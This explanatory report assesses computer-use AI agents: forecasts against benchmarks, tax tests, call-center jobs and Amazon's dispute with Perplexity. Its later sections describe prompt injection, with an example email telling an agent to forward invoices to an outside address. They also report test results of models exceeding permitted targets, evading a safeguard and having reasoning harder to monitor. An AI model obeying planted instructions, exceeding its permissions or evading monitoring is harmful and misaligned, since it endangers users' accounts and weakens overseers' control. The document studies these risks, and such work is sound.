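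This is strong evidence that coding skill carries over to at least one office task. But calculating a tax return is unusually well suited to coding, because the tax authority publishes the rules line by line. Han and colleagues' method, which repairs the program one line of the form at a time, also relied on sample returns that people had already worked out. An agent that has to decide whether a client will like a chart has no published rules or worked examples to use.

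### Priorities and unwritten knowledge

AI companies also chose to work on coding first. Douglas said that coding was more valuable and easier to improve, so it made sense to assign the next available researcher to it. Researchers also respected skill at mathematics and programming because they valued it in themselves, and few cared whether a model could build a spreadsheet better than they could.

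The part of coding agents' lead that comes from companies' priorities is the easiest to remove, because companies can change those priorities. They have done so to some extent, and the best score on OSWorld rose from 15% to 86% in less than two years. But companies are also still improving coding agents, so the level that computer-use agents have to match keeps rising.

Patel described to Amodei a difference between coding and other computer work that is harder to overcome. A software project's code records much of what a new programmer needs to know, and an agent can read it in minutes. Patel's video editors have spent months learning what he and his audience like, and most of that isn't written down. He still hires people for tasks as simple as choosing clips from a transcript, because he can't teach a model to get better at them over time.

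Amodei replied that a model can read about a million words in one session, which would take a person days or weeks, and that it does learn from what it reads. He also thought there was a good chance that AI companies would solve longer-term learning within a year or two. In Epoch AI's trial, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the organization's style, which gives Patel some support.

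### Forecasts of OSWorld scores in 2025

People have made several precise forecasts about OSWorld, which are easier to score than general arguments about data or vision. Around the start of 2025, when the record was 24.5%, AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best score at the end of that year. The median forecast was 60%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

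*AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, forecast that agents in mid-2025 would "score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks". The record at the time was 38%. That spring, Epoch AI expected OSWorld to be "close to saturated (>85%) by the end of the year".

The fourth forecast is an extrapolation from mid-2025, when the record on OSWorld was 45%. In a sample of 73 OSWorld tasks, a task of middling difficulty for agents took about 27 actions. If the length of tasks agents could do doubled every three months, they could do tasks of about 100 actions by the end of the year, enough to complete about 80% of the benchmark. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, seemed to think this was too high.

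| Forecast | Made | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | around the start of 2025 | 60% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 65% in mid-2025 | 45.2% in mid-July | 19.8 points too high |
| Epoch AI | spring 2025 | over 85% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | at least 12.4 points too high |
| Extrapolation of the trend | mid-2025 | about 80% at the end of 2025 | 72.6% | about 7 points too high |

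The 72.6% comes from Simular's system, which made ten attempts at each task and chose one. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it. Traders in one prediction market argued about whether a system with ten attempts should count. The AGI Company had reported 76.3% for its own agent in October. The choice of figure changes the size of each error, but on any of these figures the survey was too low and the two other year-end forecasts were too high.

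Whether *AI 2027*'s forecast was met on time depends on what "mid-2025" means. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found in July that agents were 20 points short of the forecast. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, but agreed that the results pointed to slightly slower progress. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) later counted the forecast as met about a month late. By then, developers were using the revised OSWorld-Verified, so the later scores come from a somewhat different test.

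The same forecasters were too optimistic about coding. AI Digest's respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. Their forecasts implied that coding would finish 28 points ahead of computer use, as measured by OSWorld, but it finished about 5 to 15 points ahead, depending on which OSWorld score is used. *AI 2027* forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, a level agents had not reached by the end of the year.

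On benchmarks of short tasks, computer use caught up faster than informed people expected. This may be partly because they misjudged the test. Epoch AI found that forecasters who gave low figures often argued that language models were bad with images, without knowing how many OSWorld tasks an agent can do through code. Meanwhile, coding agents were moving on to much longer tasks, which SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure.

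*AI 2027* predicted that companies would advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants in 2025 but that the agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, judged this prediction correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It also estimated, using measures that included coding scores, revenue and computing power, that overall AI progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed.

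### The tax-return forecast

Douglas and Bricken made a more demanding forecast, which Patel reported in a June 2025 essay. They expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, which is the end of this month. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search through email, Amazon orders and Slack messages. It would write to people for missing invoices, decide which costs were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and submit Form 1040.

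The two researchers had been more cautious in the interview. Douglas said he didn't expect an agent to do taxes "with a high degree of trust" by May 2026, though he thought it could click through the tax program TurboTax. He was sure that agents would reliably handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of 2026. He thought they could do the whole tax job by then only "if someone cares about it" enough to train a model on the tax code, which he guessed would take one person about a month.

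Patel bet against the forecast. He cited slow trials and the shortage of recordings, and argued that ideas that look simple in hindsight take years to get right. Training models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds obvious, but by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, the first OpenAI model to show the results. He expected computer use to be harder. He gave even odds that an agent could do his small business's taxes by 2028.

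Researchers have since tested 2026 models on only parts of filing a tax return. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) divides filing into collecting documents, entering the information in tax software and calculating the return, and tests only the calculation. Han and colleagues used its returns for the results above.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, from Columbia University, comes closer to Patel's description. The agent receives some facts about each of 55 invented taxpayers at the start and can learn others only by asking. The simulated taxpayer answers only the exact question, so the agent has to notice what is missing. The agent then fills in a workbook within 30 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64.0% of the returns. Fable 5.1 got the final outcome on Form 1040 right for 81.8% of them.

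| Part of the forecast | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Search email, orders and messages for records | Not part of either tax test. On a similar expense claim in *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent found the receipts but made errors in the claim |
| Write to people for missing invoices | Not part of either tax test |
| Sort out the client's papers | Tax AI drafts returns from them, and accountants correct the drafts |
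| Ask about doubtful items | *TaxLab* requires questions to a simulated taxpayer; the best model got 64.0% of returns fully right |
| Calculate the return | 38% to 66% correct for GPT-6 working directly, and 95% to 100% through a program |
| Submit it | OpenAI demonstrated an agent filling in Form 1040; accountants approve Tax AI's returns before filing |

These results fall well short of the forecast as Patel worded it. The best *TaxLab* agent got at least one key field wrong on about one return in three. Claude Opus 5.5 was about five times as likely as usual to make a mistake on medical and dental deductions, so someone with no such expenses would face a lower risk.

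None of these tests gives a score for ordinary taxpayers, who also make mistakes. Bricken, for example, said he had overpaid his taxes as a graduate student. An agent could therefore fill in the form as well as many people do and still not be good enough to file without review.

Tax AI is a better test of what Douglas said, because OpenAI did care about taxes. OpenAI's engineers worked with Thrive's for six months, and the system drafted 7,000 returns in one season. It saved accountants about a third of their preparation time, which is useful, but a system that did the whole job would have saved nearly all of it. Douglas was right that deliberate effort would lead to progress on taxes, but he greatly underestimated how much effort the job would take.

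His other forecasts for May 2026 also look too confident, judging by the closest tests. He said agents would "totally" be able to apply three effects in the photo editor Photoshop, and agreed that booking flights would be solved. But GPT-5.5, one of the leading models that spring, completed 42% of OSWorld's few tasks in the image editor GIMP when working through the screen, and a moving pop-up on a hotel site could still stop agents in June.

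Douglas's forecast for coding was more accurate. He predicted that by some time between the end of 2025 and May 2026, coding agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. He also admitted in the interview that computer use was already behind his earlier expectations. So a well-placed researcher was about right on coding but too optimistic about computer use on two occasions, which is the opposite of the pattern in AI Digest's survey. The most likely explanation is that the survey asked about short tasks with a fixed score, while Douglas was asked about jobs that people would hand over to an agent.

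### Forecasts still open

The forecasts that remain open mostly describe whole jobs. Ajeya Cotra made several in January 2026 and reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). For each kind of task, she chose one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

| Forecaster | Deadline | What counts as success | Stated chance |
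|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | end of 2026 | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the date, invitations, replies, food and decorations, within a budget and dietary limits | about 80% |
| Cotra | end of 2026 | Organize a typical wedding for 100 guests, including the venue, suppliers, replies, seating and toasts | about 20% |
| Amodei | between early 2027 and early 2029 | Edit videos so well after six months with Patel that he has no preference for a human editor with the same experience | about 50% |
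| Patel | 2028 | Do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week | 50% |
| Patel | 2032 | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 50% |

In August, Cotra could not tell whether agents had met the birthday-party standard. Every component seemed to exist, but she had found no documented example. An agent might be able to organize a child's party but take more time and money to set up than anyone wants to spend on one. The same problem affects forecasts about any job that people do once a year. Cotra was confident that no agent had organized a wedding, because doing so would be profitable and she would have heard about it.

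Cotra's easier forecast about video games came true early. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, and Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours in June. Across all her categories, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that progress on organizing events was only roughly on schedule. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favors AI.

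Amodei's forecast depends on computer use. He imagines a system that controls a screen, watches Patel's earlier interviews, reads what people write about them, studies past edits and asks the staff questions. He said that computer use "has to pass a point of reliability" first, but gave no figure. Anthropic has separately predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems will have the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner and be able to navigate the interfaces people use for digital work. Anthropic gave no success rate either, so people could disagree about whether agents already meet the part about interfaces.

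Patel's 2028 forecast was more specific. For it to come true, an agent must track down receipts on different websites, find whatever is missing, email people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. He expected impressive demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027 but said they would not be enough.

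## What would follow for work, software and security

If computer-use agents match coding agents, employers may need fewer people for some office jobs, and software makers may lose some control over how customers use their products. Agents will also have more opportunities to do damage in people's accounts. Some evidence already exists on each of these effects, although today's best agents still fail more than half of long computer tasks.

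### Jobs that consist mostly of operating software

Many office workers spend most of their day moving information between programs. A claims clerk enters details from a form into an insurance system, and a payroll clerk copies working hours into an accounting program. While they talk to customers, call center workers also look up accounts, change bookings and record what they have done. A chatbot can handle the conversation, but an agent that could also operate the company's software could complete the customer's request.

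Economists usually estimate how exposed a job is to AI by listing its tasks, often from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. People or a language model then rate whether AI could do each task or make it much faster. The job's exposure is the share of its tasks that get a high rating, sometimes weighted by importance.

These ratings don't measure how much time an employer would save. Suppose a clerk spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week entering claims, so the job counts as 60% exposed. An agent enters 70% of the claims correctly, but the clerk has to check them all to find the mistakes. If checking takes a quarter as long as entering a claim, the clerk spends 6 hours checking and another 7.2 redoing the failures. The agent then saves 10.8 hours, or 27% of the week. If it reliably pointed out its own mistakes, it would save 42%. (These figures are invented.)

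A 27% saving doesn't have to mean 27% fewer jobs either. An employer with 100 such clerks could do the same work with 73, but if lower costs brought in 37% more claims, it would still need all 100. Someone would also still have to handle the disputes and phone calls that take up the remaining 16 hours of each clerk's week. Only something like Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker could take over the whole job without any reorganization.

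Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how many jobs are at risk, because benchmark designers don't choose tasks in proportion to the work people do. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. Business and finance is one of seven areas, and administrative work is another. An agent could raise its score by improving a lot at video editing and music notation without becoming more useful to an insurance office.

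### What has happened in call centers

Call centers provide some of the clearest employment figures for exposed office work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, put global employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

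Call center employment first declined in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it rose and fell with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, but has since stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. Call center operators also plan to automate more. TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

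Figures from the Philippines seem to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (J.C. Punongbayan, The Straits Times, 2026) cites the industry's own association as reporting that the country's contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes overseas call center employment as "still skyrocketing".

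Both sets of figures could be right. Employment can fall worldwide while rising in one country, especially if companies in rich countries are moving work to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also includes business process work outside call centers, and it covers 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest decline in its latest quarter. But Rogelberg's description is hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding that call centers in middle-income countries have stalled or declined.

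AI may also have slowed the industry's growth in the Philippines without stopping it. The industry has lowered its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, counting related information technology jobs. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan, since the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year and the industry grew 3.7% in 2025. US proposals to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad could also reduce hiring, regardless of AI.

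The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The consultancy WDGC suspects the true drop is closer to 10%. Between 30% and 45% of US contact center workers leave each year, so employers still need to fill more than 750,000 vacancies annually. They can reduce their workforce considerably without layoffs by leaving some of those vacancies open.

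If employers are cutting jobs this way, young people looking for their first job should be affected most. A Stanford study from August 2026, summarized by The Straits Times, used US payroll records through June to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Employment in the more exposed occupations lagged, largely because employers were hiring less. The researchers call their results early and descriptive, and don't claim that AI caused the difference. Employers may have cut hiring in those occupations for other reasons, such as having hired too many people a few years earlier.

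Broader studies have found less evidence that AI affects employment. In June, Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization concluded the same month that AI had changed how people worked but had not yet displaced workers on a large scale. These findings don't contradict the Stanford study, because a small effect on young workers in a few occupations could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

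AI can also make call center workers more productive. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced workers improved most. Companies could respond by hiring beginners, or by handling the same number of calls with fewer people.

Timing is the strongest reason to doubt that computer-use agents caused any of this. Call center employment peaked ten months before Anthropic released its first computer-use feature, and even in September 2026 most people did not use such agents at work. If AI caused the early decline at all, chatbots are a more likely explanation. The figures therefore show how employment might respond when AI becomes able to do part of an office job, but they don't measure the effect of computer-use agents. It would be more direct evidence if employment in claims processing or payroll fell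 at companies that had adopted agents but not at similar companies that hadn't.

Even a slow decline can do harm if it removes entry-level jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of call center workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Computer-use agents could threaten many of those office jobs too. Punongbayan adds that companies will run short of experienced workers if they automate the simple tasks that beginners learn from.

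### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A company usually controls which programs can connect to its service by publishing a programming interface and setting the conditions for its use. A computer-use agent that can operate the screens made for people doesn't need that interface. AI developers present this as an advantage for their customers, but the company that runs the service may want to keep agents out.

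Amazon has taken this dispute to court. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store.

The companies mainly disagreed about whether the agent had to identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

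Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity responded that Amazon was using the suit to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She had called the decision a close one. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August.

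The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the agent works. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page but never contact Amazon's servers. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed them, as it must under the hacking law.

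Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company called Power Ventures, which kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed whether it had permission. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for helping an agent to shop.

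Smith limited the ruling to this law and these facts, and said that other kinds of claims might succeed. The ruling may not protect an agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers, because those servers would contact the website directly. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Amazon has since moved in that direction. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. A court could therefore still decide that Perplexity's agent has no right to use the store.

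### Blocking agents or building for them

Amazon can also block agents without waiting for a court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

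Amazon complained that Meta's AI assistant, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to collect and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents skip the personalized recommendations on its pages. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

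Both the security and the commercial explanations are plausible. An agent with someone's password is a security risk, but a store that earns money from advertisements also has a reason to keep out agents that never look at them. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025.

Other companies are building connections for agents, like the ones to Slack and Google Calendar that Anthropic's desktop products try before using the mouse. Amazon has not ruled out something similar for shopping. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

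An agent can work better through a good connection than through the screen, as Zhou and colleagues found once they had GPT-5.5 repair their prepared commands. A connection can also restrict what an agent can do. For example, a store could let an agent check on an order but not place a new one. That limit is hard to enforce when the agent uses the ordinary page with the customer's own login.

Agents could end up with good connections to services whose owners want them and no reliable access to services whose owners don't. Skill at operating a screen would then matter most for old or uncommon programs whose makers have done nothing about agents either way. A benchmark that uses its own copies of websites, as *OSWORLD 2.0* does, can't measure this access, so an agent might pass every test and still be unable to do someone's shopping.

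This problem probably affects computer-use agents more than coding agents. Programmers usually own the code they ask an agent to change, or work for the company that does, so no outside business can refuse the agent access. The same is true of some office work. For example, an insurer can let an agent enter claims in its own system unless the software's license forbids it. Disputes like Amazon's matter most for personal errands and other tasks on websites that belong to someone else.

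### Text that misleads the agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize the week's complaints in a mailbox, and one email contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. A person would recognize the trick or ignore it, but the agent may treat it as part of its task. Planting such instructions in a web page, file or message is called prompt injection.

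Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and everything they read while carrying it out as one stream of input. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but nothing in the design guarantees that they will. A computer-use agent reads a lot of text by strangers, including product reviews, advertisements and shared documents. It may also be logged in to the user's email and bank, so it can do serious damage if it follows instructions in that text.

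Coding agents have the same weakness, since an attacker can plant instructions in a bug report or a software package. But a programmer can run a coding agent on a separate copy of a project without giving it any passwords, while an agent that has to pay a bill needs access to a real account.

Prompt injection is still a problem for the latest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2, the general version of the model, differs only in having stricter safeguards.

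A low rate of successful attacks can still be dangerous because attackers can try many times. If an attack works on one attempt in 200 (an invented figure), an attacker who emails it to 10,000 people with agents could expect about 50 of the agents to obey. An agent that met 200 such attacks would have a 63% chance of obeying at least one, if the attempts were independent. Attackers can also study what fails and improve, so a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too low.

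It is less clear how much harm this has caused in practice. In its case against Perplexity, Amazon argued that security researchers had confirmed the risks of Comet, but Smith found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that it had already dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. Amazon had every reason to present strong evidence of harm to its own store, but it had little. However, the court was deciding whether to keep Perplexity out of one store, not whether such agents are safe in general.

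### Damage that a benchmark score can miss

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is trying to trick it. Most benchmarks check only whether the requested result exists at the end, not what else the agent changed. An agent could produce the requested report but leave a secret key, which programs use like a password, where strangers can read it. It could also fill the disk with temporary files, so that other programs stop working.

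*OSWORLD 2.0* checks for side effects of this kind, including a leaked key and a filled disk, in safety reports separate from the main score. This separation lets readers tell whether an agent is incapable or careless. But the published completion rates don't measure carelessness, so an agent that scores 40% may have completed some of those tasks in a way that no employer would accept.

OpenAI has tested models on computer tasks it chose as likely to provoke bad behavior. The table shows how often each model failed. AutoReview is a safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that can block the model's actions.

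| Model | Failure rate | Failure rate with AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-6 Astra failed about one task in 42, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than one in five. Claude models also improved, with Fable 5.1 failing about half as often as Fable 5. The tasks were designed to cause trouble, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The test is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks suited its newest model. OpenAI ran all the models in the first column with the same general harness and without the extra protections its customers normally get.

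The AutoReview safeguard prevented about four-fifths of the failures of the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving it only 2.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A company could therefore make an agent considerably safer without waiting for a better model, at least against mistakes that a reviewer can recognize.

A safeguard is less useful if the model tries to get around it. In another internal test, OpenAI made AutoReview possible to evade and gave GPT-6 Astra tasks it could finish only by doing so. The model never tried to evade a refusal. In a cybersecurity test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

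OpenAI's monitoring systems check its models' written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behavior. In the same release, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when the model has been told to evade these systems. OpenAI thinks this is partly because GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. So although GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less often in tests, people may find it harder to notice when it does.

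### Whether an agent that needs watching has matched coding agents

A computer-use agent could complete as many tasks as a coding agent, and tasks just as long, but still be unsafe to leave alone with someone's accounts. Whether it had reached the threshold would depend on whether people wanted to know what it could do or whether they could safely let it work unsupervised.

There is a good case that a computer-use agent could match coding agents even if it still needed supervision. Coding agents aren't safe without supervision either, and programmers find them useful because they can limit what the agents change and review the results. GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong coding model even though it failed more than a fifth of OpenAI's safety tasks. It would be inconsistent to require computer-use agents to work safely alone when coding agents never had to. Needing supervision also wouldn't change an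 agent's score against the human baseline or the length of the tasks it can complete.

The case against is that people delegate work to save time, and some work takes more time to supervise than other work. A programmer can test an agent's code all at once when it is finished, but someone whose agent answers customers or pays suppliers has to check each message or payment before it goes out. If the agent needs approval every few minutes, its users might as well do the job themselves.

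The first answer is more convincing if the threshold is what agents can do, and the second if it is whether people routinely delegate work to them. Mistakes in code are often easier to contain, so computer-use agents may have to be safer than coding agents before people rely on them as much.

Better products can reduce that difference. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra in Codex can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for the user before making consequential decisions. An agent could also prepare a whole expense claim and leave only the final submission to its user, or buy supplies with a card that has a low spending limit. These arrangements suit jobs with one risky step at the end, but help much less in jobs such as customer support, where almost every action affects someone else.
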